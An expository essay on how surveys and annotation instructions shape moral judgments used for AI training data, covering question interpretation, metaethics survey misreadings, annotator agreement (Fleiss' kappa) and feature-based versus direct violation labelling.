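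Developers cannot hold a weekend meeting about every pair of chatbot replies. They might instead use deliberation to set a general policy for annotators to apply, but the labels would then record how annotators applied the policy rather than their own conclusions.

### Whether people defer to improved judgment

A developer who relies on deliberation also needs people who didn't take part to accept its results. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes, 2022) surveyed about 1,000 American online workers on how society should settle moral disagreements. For each of seven procedures, participants rated whether a good social policy is one that results from it. The procedures included democracy, a debate between well-intentioned experts and thinking for a long time.

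In their longer account, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe describe four scenarios in which participants rated the procedures. The first left the setting open. The second was a future society in which everyone is well-meaning and much smarter than the smartest people today. In the third, that society reached the opposite of the participant's own moral view, and in the fourth it did so on abortion specifically. Average agreement was highest in the second scenario and lowest in the fourth. Even in the fourth, participants on average agreed with six of the seven procedures, all except relying on friends and family.

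This is some evidence that people will accept a procedure that goes against them, but weaker evidence that they defer to their own improved judgment, because the statements were about good policy. Someone who loses a vote on abortion can accept the law and still believe it permits something terrible. Thinking for a long time is the closest of the seven to private reflection, and agreement with it barely differed between the first two scenarios. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe suggest that people think it improves values no matter who does it. They also acknowledge that a habit of agreeing with any statement may have raised the ratings.

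Many participants seem to have expected reflection to support their own moral views. Most thought the procedures would produce results a bit more like their own views, and over 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds about a moral belief in the next ten years. Those who expected a procedure to move towards their view also tended to rate it higher. The correlations were all below 0.5, so this expectation accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

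It can also be reasonable to trust a procedure and reject its result. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that abortion is permissible and thinks that a certain procedure gives the right answer 80% of the time. If *c* is her confidence and *r* is the procedure's reliability, then after the procedure contradicts her, the probability that she was right is

*c*(1 − *r*) / (*c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*r*)

which is 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. She should be less confident than before, but she should change her mind only if she thinks the procedure is more reliable than she was confident, which here means above 90%. A survey that asks only whether the procedure is a good one can't show whether she would.

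In a follow-up survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found that rewording the answer options made little difference. Agreement fell when the people making the decision had different moral or political views from the participant, and it was much lower when benevolent AIs replaced the wise humans of the future society. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that people trust human decision-makers more than AIs. Some participants may not have believed that the AIs would be benevolent, and so rated a more dangerous arrangement than the one in the question.

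## The view that answers depend on what people think they are being asked

On one view of surveys, respondents routinely answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. For example, a participant who doubted that Hobbhahn and Landgrebe's benevolent AIs would really be benevolent was answering a different question from theirs. Such an answer can mislead the researcher even if it is sincere, carefully considered and unchanged a month later.

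The theory behind this view comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who wanted to explain how people communicate more than their words literally mean. He thought that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them, and he described what cooperation involves in a list of maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, a speaker gives as much information as the listener needs and no more. If a host tells you that some of the guests have left, you gather that others are still there, because otherwise he would have said "all". Under the maxim of relevance, a speaker keeps to what matters for the conversation. If you ask whether Ann can cook and a friend replies that her kitchen is very clean, you will probably gather that she can't cook well.

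Kauppinen doubted that researchers could apply this to questionnaires. He asked whom respondents are talking to when they tick a box, and what they assume that person believes. Cullen, drawing on survey researchers such as Norbert Schwarz, answers that they are talking to the researcher, in a rather one-sided conversation. They can't ask what the researcher meant, so they look for clues in what is on the page and assume it was put there for a reason. If the researcher asks whether they enjoy jelly beans and then whether they enjoy junk food, they will take the second question to be about other junk food, because they have already answered about jelly beans and assume the researcher doesn't want the same information twice.

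### Clues in the numbers and answer options

The numbers on a scale can be a clue to what a question is asking. In an experiment by Schwarz that Cullen recounts, people rated how successful they had been in life. One group used a scale from 0 to 10 and the other a scale from −5 to +5. Both scales had eleven points and the same labels, "not at all successful" at the bottom and "extremely successful" at the top. On the first scale, 34% of people chose a number below the midpoint, compared with 13% on the second.

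"Not at all successful" can mean that someone has no notable successes or that she has failed. A scale that starts at 0 suggests the first meaning, while one with negative numbers suggests the second, and fewer people think of themselves as failures. On Cullen's reading, both groups of respondents answered sensibly but understood the question differently. A researcher who missed the ambiguity might conclude instead that people's opinions of their own lives are so weakly held that the numbering of a scale can change them.

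The same thing could happen in a moral survey. Suppose the bottom of the scale is labeled "not at all wrong". If that point is numbered 0, a respondent who thinks it is merely permissible to divert the trolley can choose it. If it is numbered −5, she may reasonably take negative numbers to mean that an act is good, and choose 0 instead. Her opinion of the act would be the same, but the researcher would record it at the bottom of one scale and the middle of the other.

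Cullen thinks experimental philosophers have often given such clues by accident. Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, for example, asked whether Dave, the man with a "special feeling" about a coin, "really knew" how it would land or "only believed" it. Cullen points out that "really" raises the standard for saying Dave knew, while "only" lowers the standard for saying he believed. Offering the two as alternatives also shows respondents that the researchers think the difference between real knowledge and mere belief matters. Even the quotation marks around "special feeling" may suggest that the researchers don't think much of it.

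To see how much this mattered, Cullen changed the answer options for other stories by the same researchers. In one, Jill has had a Buick for years, so her friend Bob believes that she drives an American car. Thieves have stolen the Buick, but Jill has replaced it with another American car, so Bob is right by luck. When the options were "really knows" and "only believes", 29% of respondents chose "really knows", much as in the original study. When the options were "knows" and "does not know", 42% chose "knows".

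The effect was larger for a story about Charles, who always estimates the temperature correctly because a falling rock rewired his brain, although he has no idea that this has happened. When the options were "really knows" and "only believes", 28% answered that he "really knows" the temperature. When they were "knows" and "does not know", 57% answered that he "knows" it. Two further stories gave similar results. Cullen's experiments show that the wording of the options can change the majority answer, but they can't show which word was responsible, because he made all the changes at once.

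He also compared forced choices with scales. He told people that their ancestors two thousand years ago had excellent reasons for believing the Earth was flat, and asked whether those ancestors knew it was flat. Under forced choice, 86% said no. On a seven-point scale, 34% chose the "no" end. That comparison exaggerates the change, because people who leaned towards "no" could now choose a milder answer. Counting everyone on the "no" side and half of those at the midpoint gives 56%, which is still a drop of 30 points.

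One explanation is that a scale gives people room to express mixed opinions. Cullen suggests that it also leads them to think the researcher finds the question complicated. A respondent who sees seven options for a question that seems obvious may look for a subtler meaning and decide, for example, that "know" here means "feel sure". People who used the scale were also less likely to say they were very confident in their answers (35%, compared with over half of those who had only two options).

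Most participants were of high-school age and found the surveys by browsing a quiz website. Since they chose which quizzes to take, the groups may have differed in other ways. Cullen repeated the experiments and got results within five percentage points each time. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the people who took each quiz could still have differed consistently.

People from different cultures may also interpret the same questionnaire differently. Weinberg and his colleagues found that students from different cultural backgrounds gave different answers to their stories, and concluded that the students' intuitions differed. Cullen cites research in which Chinese participants paid more attention to conversational norms than Western participants did. Two groups with the same intuitions about knowledge could give different answers if they interpreted "really" differently.

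### A tick as a remark

If Cullen is right, a researcher should work out what a respondent thought she was being asked before inferring her opinion from her answer. Ludwig (2007), in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, gives several reasons why this is hard. A respondent may answer according to what a sentence would normally imply, rather than what it strictly means. She may read more into a story than the researcher intended, or bring in beliefs about how the world usually works. She may also think the researcher wants to know what people would say.

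Ludwig also distinguishes four proper answers to a yes-or-no question about a story: yes, no, that the story doesn't give enough information, and that the question assumes something false. A forced choice between "permissible" and "not permissible" leaves out the last two.

Ludwig's remedy is to teach respondents what a thought experiment is for and what their answers should rest on, as philosophy students are taught. That makes sense for his purposes, since he wants to analyse concepts and thinks philosophers can do it largely by examining their own judgments. It is less useful for finding out what the public thinks about pushing the man, because trained respondents would no longer be typical of the public.

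### Asking people what they thought the question meant

A simpler approach is to ask respondents how they understood the question. In a *think-aloud protocol*, a respondent says what she is thinking as she reads a question and chooses an answer, and an interviewer occasionally reminds her to keep talking. If she mutters "well, it's not against the law", the interviewer learns something about how she understood the question that her ticked answer would not show. A *comprehension probe* is a follow-up question, such as "What did you take 'acceptable' to mean?" or "Can you put that question in your own words?" Survey researchers often use both in cognitive interviews, usually before the main survey.

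Even a small number of interviews can reveal a common misreading. If a fraction *m* of people misread a question in a way that an interview would expose, the chance that *n* interviews will turn up at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If 10% of people misread a question, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of 20 interviewees will misread it. Estimating how common the misreading is takes many more people, which is one reason to put probes in the survey itself.

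Both methods have drawbacks. Explaining herself aloud may make a respondent think harder, so a researcher who wanted her first reaction may get a more considered judgment. With a probe, she may invent a sensible interpretation afterwards. Even so, the comments written by Cullen's student respondents at Melbourne University were useful. Many of those who chose "only believes" explained that, as one put it, "nobody can ever truly KNOW anything". They had chosen the answer most philosophers would give, but they apparently thought the question was whether anybody can be certain of anything.

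The best-documented misreadings of moral questions come from research on *metaethics*, the study of what moral claims are and whether any of them are true independently of what people think. Most commonly, researchers present a moral claim, such as that robbing a bank is wrong, and tell participants that someone disagrees with them about it. They then ask whether both people can be correct or at least one must be mistaken. They count "one must be mistaken" as a sign of objectivism and "both can be correct" as a sign of relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to a person's or culture's standards.

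Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, argue that most participants don't understand the question this way. In a 2008 study, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley had asked participants why they thought the other person disagreed, and excluded 7 of the 102 responses because they didn't treat the disagreement as genuine. Bush and Moss obtained 100 of the explanations and reclassified them. Only about 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes, as the researchers intended. Another 44% attributed it to something else, and 15% were unclear. Participants often supposed that the other person was imagining special circumstances, such as a bank robber in desperate need. Two people thinking of different robberies can both be correct even if morality is objective.

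The 44% comes from Bush's own coding. Goodwin and Darley looked at almost the same set of explanations and excluded only 7%, so the true rate is uncertain. James Beebe's studies don't depend on anyone's coding. Beebe asked the same kind of question about two people who disagreed over a plain fact that nobody can check, such as whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday. In the United States, 45% of participants answered that both people could be correct, and the figures in China, Poland and Ecuador were between 48% and 53%. When the disagreement was about whether New York City is further north than Los Angeles, only 8% said so.

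Hardly anyone can believe that Caesar's wine is relative to culture. Bush and Moss suggest that participants confused two readings of the question:

- It is possible that the two people are both correct.
- It is possible that the first person is correct, and it is possible that the second person is.

Someone who has no idea what Caesar drank should accept the second statement, whatever she thinks about truth. Children's explanations support this interpretation. Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues asked children about mysteries such as why a dog didn't eat its food. One child who thought two people could both be right explained that "there's no way to know for sure". Among the nine-year-olds who thought both could be right, 66% appealed to uncertainty.

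How participants interpret the question may explain a well-known finding. Most participants give objectivist answers about some moral issues and relativist answers about others, and many researchers have concluded that ordinary people hold both views, depending on the issue. But participants tend to give objectivist answers where nearly everyone agrees, as on murder, and relativist answers where opinion is divided, as on euthanasia, so their answers may only reflect how sure they are about each issue. Repeating the studies wouldn't settle the matter, because people can misread a question the same way every time.

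### Hearing "Is this morally acceptable?"

The question "Is this morally acceptable?" has several natural readings, as a question about objective truth does, though it looks much easier. Respondents might be asked about a man who stops visiting his mother in a nursing home because she no longer recognises him. One might take the question to be about the law and answer yes, because he has no legal duty to visit. Another might take it to be about custom and answer no, because people where the respondent lives would be shocked. A third might take it to be about tolerance and answer yes, because she would not interfere in another family's affairs. A fourth might consult her own conscience and answer no, because she thinks he owes his mother company whether or not his mother knows who he is.

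Marta could hold all four of these opinions, and her answer would then depend entirely on which question she thought the researcher was asking. Adding "morally" should stop most people from answering about the law, but it does less to clarify whether the question is about conscience, custom or tolerance. "Acceptable" can mean "good enough to put up with", as in "an acceptable hotel room", and a respondent can put up with conduct that she thinks is wrong.

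Misreadings like these can do more damage than random guessing, because they can reverse the difference between two acts. Suppose a fraction *m* of respondents take the question to be about the law. If *p* is the share who would call the act acceptable as a matter of conscience, and *q* the share who would call it acceptable as a matter of law, the survey records

(1 − *m*)*p* + *mq*

In a hypothetical country, adultery is legal and growing cannabis is not. As a matter of conscience, 10% of people find adultery acceptable and 60% find growing a cannabis plant acceptable. As a matter of law, the figures are 90% and 5%. If a survey asks about conscience but half the respondents answer about the law, the results will show that 50% accept adultery and about 33% accept growing the cannabis plant, which reverses the true order. With these numbers, the order reverses if more than 37% of respondents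 misread the question this way.

A probe asking respondents why they answered as they did would quickly expose the problem. "Because it's none of my business" is a reason for tolerance, while "because he hasn't broken any law" shows that the respondent was thinking about the law, or at least that she thinks the law settles what is moral. A researcher would need a second probe to tell which of these explains her answer.

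### What better wording can repair

The obvious reply is that researchers should write clearer questions. Instead of asking whether the son's conduct is morally acceptable, a researcher could ask, "Leaving aside the law and what other people think, do you yourself believe it was wrong of him to stop visiting?" and then question a few dozen people to check that they understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the field notes that the assumptions connecting a survey to a philosophical claim can themselves be tested. Cullen's own work supports this reply, since he reports that one question-order effect disappeared when he explained the task to respondents.

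The reply works well for a word with two common meanings, but respondents will also look for clues in the new wording. If the researcher tells them to set aside the law and other people's opinions, some will infer that he expects their own view to differ from these. The revised question may correct one misunderstanding but cause another, so he has to test it too.

Rewriting has been less successful in metaethics. One early questionnaire asked people whether they agreed that "what is moral varies on the basis of context and society". A relativist would agree, but so might anyone who has noticed that societies have different moral codes. So might an objectivist who thinks it is always wrong to insult people needlessly, and knows that a gesture can be an insult in one country and harmless in another. Onurcan Yilmaz and Hasan Bahçekapili, the psychologists who wrote the questionnaire, saw the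 problem and wrote new items. One was the statement that no ethical principles are so important that they should be part of any code of ethics. Some respondents thought this was about whether moral rules should be written down. Bush and Moss say that such misreadings remained common in several improved scales, though they give examples rather than rates.

Asking people directly whether a moral question has an "objectively true" answer, as Matthew Fisher and colleagues had done, didn't work either. Bush and Moss asked 57 American online workers what it means to say that moral truth is objective. Bush judged that three of them gave the intended meaning, that moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and Moss judged that none did. About 40% gave something closer to the opposite, for instance that everyone has different views about what is moral. Others took "objective" to mean "unbiased",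 which it can also mean.

These results probably understate how many people would have understood the original question, because defining a word is harder than understanding it in a sentence. The coding was also strict. Moss and Bush came to doubt even the answer "it means it's a fact, not an opinion", because a relativist can believe in moral facts too. Still, a question that two in five people may understand backwards is unreliable. Moss et al. (2025) note that terms also vary between studies, which have used "objectivism", "realism" and "absolutism" for the same position, and the same term for different positions.

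*Anti-Realist Pluralism* (Pölzler and Wright 2019) proposes a new experimental design that takes these worries into account when measuring people's intuitions about moral objectivity. Another option is to teach participants the relevant distinctions before asking for their views. Bush and Moss see some promise in this, but doubt that a short survey can teach what students often fail to grasp after weeks of classes. Even if the teaching succeeded, the answers would show what people think after some philosophical training rather than before it. Someone who has never wondered whether moral truths depend on human minds may have no opinion about it, however clearly the question is asked.

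Most moral surveys use more familiar questions. Bush and Moss contrast questions about moral truth with everyday ones, such as whether it was wrong of Alex to make a rude remark about a colleague at a party. People discuss such things all the time, so we shouldn't assume that 44% of respondents misread a question about the footbridge, and finding the rate for moral vignettes requires probes of those vignettes.

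Even with clear wording, the researcher still has to choose a format. Cullen says the results will reflect whichever format the researcher picks, but doesn't claim that forced choices or scales are faulty. Better wording also can't clarify answers that have already been collected. A researcher who stored only the ticks can rewrite "morally acceptable" for the next survey, but can't find out which of last year's respondents were thinking about the law.

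## Annotators reporting their own view or applying a given rule

A survey researcher tries to word a question so that respondents understand it as she does. An AI developer can also give annotators written rules for when to answer yes. For example, the content guidelines used by Facebook's moderators were 300 pages long when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. An annotator who follows guidelines like these is applying their rules rather than giving her own opinion of a post. Röttger and colleagues argue that developers should decide in advance whether they want annotators to give their opinions or apply a rule, and should say openly which they chose.

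### Why developers should choose

Belief-survey annotation suits researchers who want to know how opinions vary. In one such use, people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic. Rule-applying annotation suits a company that needs a model to enforce its content policy consistently. If a developer gives annotators only a vague definition, the labels serve neither purpose, because some annotators will try to follow the definition while others go by their own opinions, and the developer won't know which labels are which.

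The developer's choice also affects what a disagreement means. Suppose four annotators mark a post as hateful and a fifth doesn't. If the developer asked for opinions, the fifth annotator may just have a different one, though she may also have misread the post. If the developer asked them to apply a policy, either somebody has misapplied it or the policy is unclear, and the developer needs to fix the problem.

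Both kinds of annotation take a lot of work to do well. To represent the opinions of a population, a developer needs dozens or hundreds of annotators for each item. One team collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. Good guidelines take a long time to write and learn, and somebody has to decide whose view of hate speech goes into them, but anyone can read published guidelines and object to them.

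Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English-language datasets about hate speech and other abuse, and judged that two did not clearly ask annotators either to report their own view or to apply a given rule. One of these gave annotators 11 detailed criteria, but one criterion was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which can depend on the annotator's own view.

Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, endorsed the advice to choose as good practice, and some recent projects state their choice plainly. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), 36 annotators labelled tweets under a "prescriptive framework" that followed Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. The instructions in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), by contrast, say that no text has a single correct rating because everyone perceives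 it differently. They also say that the researchers will train a model on the average ratings, but averaging discards much of the variety the researchers asked for.

### Three groups and 200 posts

To show how much the instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 online workers in the UK to three groups of 20. All three groups marked the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

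The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and were asked to ignore what other people might think. The second group said whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. They had detailed guidelines and were asked to disregard their own feelings. The third group answered the same question as the second, but had only a short definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group, such as women, or targets people for belonging to one.

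| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

*Fleiss' kappa* measures how much annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose *n* annotators label every item, and *n*ᵢⱼ of them put item *i* in category *j*. Agreement on that item is the share of pairs of annotators who gave it the same label:

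*P*ᵢ = Σⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ(*n*ᵢⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

If 16 of 20 annotators mark a post as not hateful and 4 mark it as hateful, *P*ᵢ is (16 × 15 + 4 × 3)/(20 × 19), or about 66%. The average of *P*ᵢ over all items is *P*. If *p*ⱼ is the share of all labels that fall in category *j*, two annotators who labelled at random in those proportions would agree with probability *P*ₑ = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ². Kappa is then

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

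It is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts.

The first group's agreement of 73.9% is poor when measured by kappa. The group's figures imply a *P*ₑ of about 67%, which would happen if roughly four in five labels were the same. Annotators therefore agreed only about 7 percentage points more often than if they had labelled at random in the same proportions. For the group with guidelines, chance agreement was about 71% and actual agreement was 94%.

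Guidelines would probably have less effect on ordinary posts. The researchers picked only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so there was a lot of disagreement for guidelines to remove. The prompt for the third group also left out the request to disregard personal feelings. That sentence alone is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap between the second and third groups, but a fourth group given the sentence and no guidelines could have shown how much of the gap it explains.

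Annotators in the third group, who were given a short definition, agreed with each other no more than those who gave their own opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little instruction tend to fall back on their own views. This result should worry developers most, because a developer who adds a two-line definition to her question may believe the labels apply her policy when they mostly record annotators' opinions.

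### Agreement without conviction

A high kappa shows that annotators gave the same answers, but they may not believe those answers. For example, a policy might count any post containing a certain slur as hate speech, including one where a member of the insulted group uses the slur to greet a friend. Suppose 10 of 20 annotators personally find that post hateful and 10 don't. If the developer asks for their own views, the share of annotator pairs who agree is (10 × 9 + 10 × 9)/(20 × 19), or 47%. If she asks them to apply the policy, all 20 can mark the post as hate speech, and agreement rises to 100% without anyone changing their mind.

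Nobody in Röttger and colleagues' experiment answered both questions, so the results can't show how many annotators marked posts against their own convictions. Because the assignment was random, the group with guidelines probably held opinions about as varied as the first group's, though reading the guidelines may have persuaded some of them. To find out, a researcher could ask annotators for their own view of each post after they had applied the rule.

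High agreement doesn't show that annotators applied the rule correctly either, since kappa would also be high if they all misread it in the same way. And a label that is correct under one rule may be wrong under another. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a paper on image moderation, shows pictures that an existing dataset had labelled as sexual, violent or illegal activity. Its creators relabelled them as not violating their own policy on sexually explicit, violent or dangerous content. Both sets of labels could be right under their own rules.

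Annotators also use their own judgment even when they have a rule. In the pilot for *PAM* (2025), raters had to score chatbot replies only for compliance with a written policy, but they tended to confuse compliance with general quality. They also marked replies down because the user's request was badly phrased. To address this, the researchers answered raters' questions over a messaging channel throughout the study.

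Annotators may still disagree even after repeatedly revising a rule. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They disagreed on 31 posts in a random sample, settled 21 of them by discussion and refined the guidelines. Using the refined guidelines, they still disagreed on 120 posts in one of the remaining sets and 163 in another, mostly over whether a post was rude, intolerant or threatening. They agreed completely on the set of safe posts.

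This affects whom developers should hire. Bhandari accepts annotators who don't share the experiences of the people a post attacks, if the guidelines are strict enough. Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group even when annotators apply a rule, because every rule has gaps that people fill from their own experience. The disagreements over Bluesky posts favour using a diverse group, at least for categories such as rudeness.

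### Asking about features or about violations

Another way to limit the role of opinion is to ask annotators only about facts and let a computer apply the rule. Annotators would say whether a skirt is short, and the computer would work out whether it breaks the dress code. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same results as asking people directly about violations.

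The researchers invented four rules and collected 2,000 images or comments for each. Some participants never saw the rule and only said whether each of three features was present. If a participant marked any of the three, the researchers counted that as finding a violation. Other participants read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item under each condition.

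| Rule | Features that break it | Extra violations implied by feature labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dress code | High skin exposure; text or images on clothing; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
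| Forum comments | Negative remarks about such things as race or religion; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

Feature labels implied more violations under all four rules. The difference was concentrated in contentious items, which the researchers defined as those with at least 20% disagreement among the feature labels. For meals, the two conditions differed significantly on 38% of all items and 63% of contentious ones. For comments, they differed significantly on only 3.5% of all items. A test at the usual 5% threshold can flag up to 5% of items by chance, so this is weak evidence about any particular comment. The evidence for comments comes from the average over all 2,000.

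People who know they are judging school clothes might have a different standard for "high skin exposure" from people just looking at a picture. To check this, the researchers added a condition in which participants marked features after learning what they were for, such as whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". Their answers still differed significantly from direct judgments of violation. The added context made no significant difference to the feature labels for meals and dogs, and for comments it increased the share of items that differed, from about 4% to 10%. Missing context is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, these participants didn't see the rule or know that marking a feature would count as a violation, so the experiment doesn't rule out that people answer differently when they know the consequences.

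Balagopalan and colleagues suggest just such an explanation. Participants may have considered it worse to accuse somebody wrongly than to miss a violation, and so gave close cases the benefit of the doubt. Suppose a wrong "yes" costs *a* and a wrong "no" costs *b*. Somebody who wants to minimise the expected cost should say yes only if her confidence that the feature is present is above

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

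If a wrong accusation is as bad as a missed violation, the threshold for reporting a violation is 50% confidence. If a wrong accusation is twice as bad, the threshold is 67%. A participant who is 60% sure that a skirt counts as short would then mark "short skirt" when asked about features, but "no violation" when asked about the dress code.

The gap was larger for meals and dogs than for clothes and comments. Reluctance to accuse somebody doesn't explain this very well, because it should make the gap largest for clothes and comments, where there is obviously a person to accuse. Sugar content and a dog's size may be hard to judge from a photograph, which would create more close cases. Participants may also have interpreted the rules by their purpose, as Flanagan and colleagues' participants sometimes did. For example, a bowl of cereal contains less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables,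 but a participant might decide that the school didn't mean to ban ordinary breakfast foods.

### Whether three questions just produce more mistakes

Part of the gap may come from the way the researchers built the feature labels. A participant in the feature condition had three chances to mark something by mistake, and one was enough to create a violation. If she wrongly marks an absent feature 5% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

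1 − (1 − 0.05)³ ≈ 14%

Someone who gave a single verdict with the same 5% error rate would wrongly report a violation only 5% of the time. So even if people judged facts and violations in the same way, the two rates would differ by 9 points, which is more than the gap for clothes or comments.

But compounding can only affect the combined verdict, not how often people mark any single feature. Participants marked 11 of the 12 features more often when they were asked only about features, so compounding can't be the whole explanation, although it may well have made the gaps bigger.

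The result for single features also has a weakness, because participants in the violation condition marked features as reasons for a verdict they gave on the same screen. Somebody who had just answered that a meal didn't break the rule had a motive to leave "fried food" blank. Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference in verdicts between people who gave them before assessing the features and people who gave them after, but people could still have adjusted the features to fit their verdicts. A useful comparison would apply the any-of-three rule to the features each group marked, so that extra chances to make a mistake would inflate both totals.

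### What the labels do to a trained model

Balagopalan and colleagues also trained image and text models on each kind of label, then tested how well the models predicted people's direct judgments of violation. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and more likely to predict violations where people saw none. On average, using feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For forum comments, training a small model on direct judgments instead of feature labels improved performance by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model.

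A model trained on direct judgments has an advantage when it is tested against direct judgments. The comparison shows which labels better predict human verdicts, but it doesn't measure the quality of those verdicts. That is the right test for a school that wants a model to decide as its staff would. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should start from the facts or from a verdict. They note that US Supreme Court justices vote on the outcome of a case before one of them writes up the reasons.

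They also classify both of Röttger and colleagues' questions as descriptive. They treat hatefulness as a subjective fact about a post, and count only a verdict that the post violates a policy as a normative judgment. The experiments on skirts and fried food can't settle whether hatefulness should count as a fact, because calling a post hateful condemns it in a way that calling a meal fried doesn't.

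### Linking labels to guidelines

Researchers have since tried to record which part of a rule an annotator relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method in which annotators see the guidelines but not the final labels. They mark which guidelines apply to each item, and a predefined table converts those guidelines into a label. If the company later changes which guidelines count as violations, it can update the table without paying for the annotation again.

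In a small trial, four annotators worked on 200 sentences from news articles, using 12 guidelines for deciding whether a sentence was subjective. One pair labelled the sentences in the usual way, while the other marked which guidelines applied. The second pair chose different guidelines in 115 cases, but in 66 of these their choices led to the same label, which an ordinary dataset would record as agreement. In 58 of those 66 cases, they had chosen no guidelines in common.

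The pair who used the usual method reported relying more on their own criteria as the study went on, and consulting the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. Ruggeri and colleagues acknowledge that the pair may have learned the guidelines well enough not to need to consult them, but we can't tell from their labels whether they did. Annotators who marked guidelines took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for those who assigned ordinary labels. Only two people used each method, so some of that difference may be due to the individuals.

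The main disagreement about this method is whether annotators should know the final label. In an earlier project on antisemitism, Jikeli and colleagues asked annotators for both a label and the guideline behind it. Ruggeri and colleagues object that annotators could choose the label first and look for a guideline to justify it, so they hide the labels. Hiding them makes the method very similar to Balagopalan and colleagues' feature condition, in which participants marked features without seeing the rule. If the same effect occurs, a company that used the method to enforce a policy would record more violations than if its annotators had judged violations directly. The trial on news sentences can't show whether this would happen, because writing a subjective sentence isn't wrong.

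Records of this kind can also help to find bad guidelines. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) had annotators answer nine yes-or-no questions about sentences in commercial documents, such as claims about cost or safety. They measured how consistently annotators applied each criterion using only the sentences where a minimum number of annotators had marked it. Otherwise a rare criterion would look reliable just because everyone agrees that it is usually absent. If a criterion is relevant to 20 of 1,000 sentences and annotators split on all 20, they are still unanimous about the other 98%.

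Most of the instability came from a few criteria. Experts had also intended each sentence to belong to only one category, but nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one. Rair and colleagues point out that annotators can split because a criterion is vague or because people legitimately see the matter differently. Their method shows a developer where annotators disagree, but not which of these is the reason.

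### Moral comments about AI-generated images

In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) looked at the reasons annotators give. They asked 637 people to judge the safety of 1,000 AI-generated images, along with the text prompts that produced them. Annotators could tick categories such as violence, sexual content and stereotypes, and add comments. An automated classifier found moral sentiment in 24.4% of the 5,372 comments, but none in the task instructions.

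Annotators were instructed to give their "genuine opinion" and to refer to their "unique values" and personal experiences. This was much closer to belief-survey annotation than to applying a rule, so their moral comments are unsurprising. The instructions were neutral only in the sense that the classifier didn't detect any moral language in them. The study doesn't show that annotators with a detailed policy would ignore it in favour of their own values.

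The figure of 24.4% is also uncertain. The classifier, a version of GPT-4o with special instructions, did poorly on Reddit posts that people had already coded. It found only 42% of the posts that expressed care for others, its best result for any of the six moral concerns. When it flagged a post for purity, a concern related to disgust, it was wrong about two-thirds of the time. The comments also came unevenly from the annotators, a third of whom wrote none while 14% wrote more than 20 each.

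The comments are more informative than the percentage because they show how differently people can understand "harmful". A dataset that stored only the ratings would omit these explanations. Many annotators marked an image of a sleeping man covered in red paint as violent, and one explained that people would think the paint was blood. Others treated a badly drawn face as a sign of pain, although the task didn't mention image quality. Some judged the prompt as well as the picture, despite instructions to concentrate on the picture.

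Wang and colleagues also asked annotators how harmful or offensive they found each image, and how harmful or offensive other people would find it. On average, 79% of annotators gave higher ratings when predicting other people's reactions than when reporting their own.

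## Personal judgment or a guess at what others think

If Wang and colleagues had asked only whether each image was offensive, some annotators might have given their own opinion and others might have guessed the public's. On one view of moral surveys, people who mark an act as wrong are often estimating a shared norm, a standard that people in a community jointly recognise, whatever they think of it themselves.

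For some purposes, a researcher wants to know the norm. Suppose a company is building an assistant that helps people write letters of condolence. It needs to know which jokes would upset a grieving family, so an annotator who enjoys jokes at funerals is more useful if she reports what most families would think. She can also tell the company about many people's views instead of only her own. Averaging personal opinions might not reveal the norm, because a community can have a norm that few of its members like.

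People's estimates of a norm are a poor guide to whether they endorse it. Suppose most people in a town used to think mothers of small children shouldn't work full-time, but have privately changed their minds. If they answer a survey with the norm they grew up with, the researcher will miss the change.

### Three beliefs about one act

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes several kinds of belief about a norm. An *empirical expectation* is a belief that other people follow it. A *normative expectation* is a belief that other people think you should follow it, and may punish you if you don't. A *personal normative belief* is your own opinion of what people should do.

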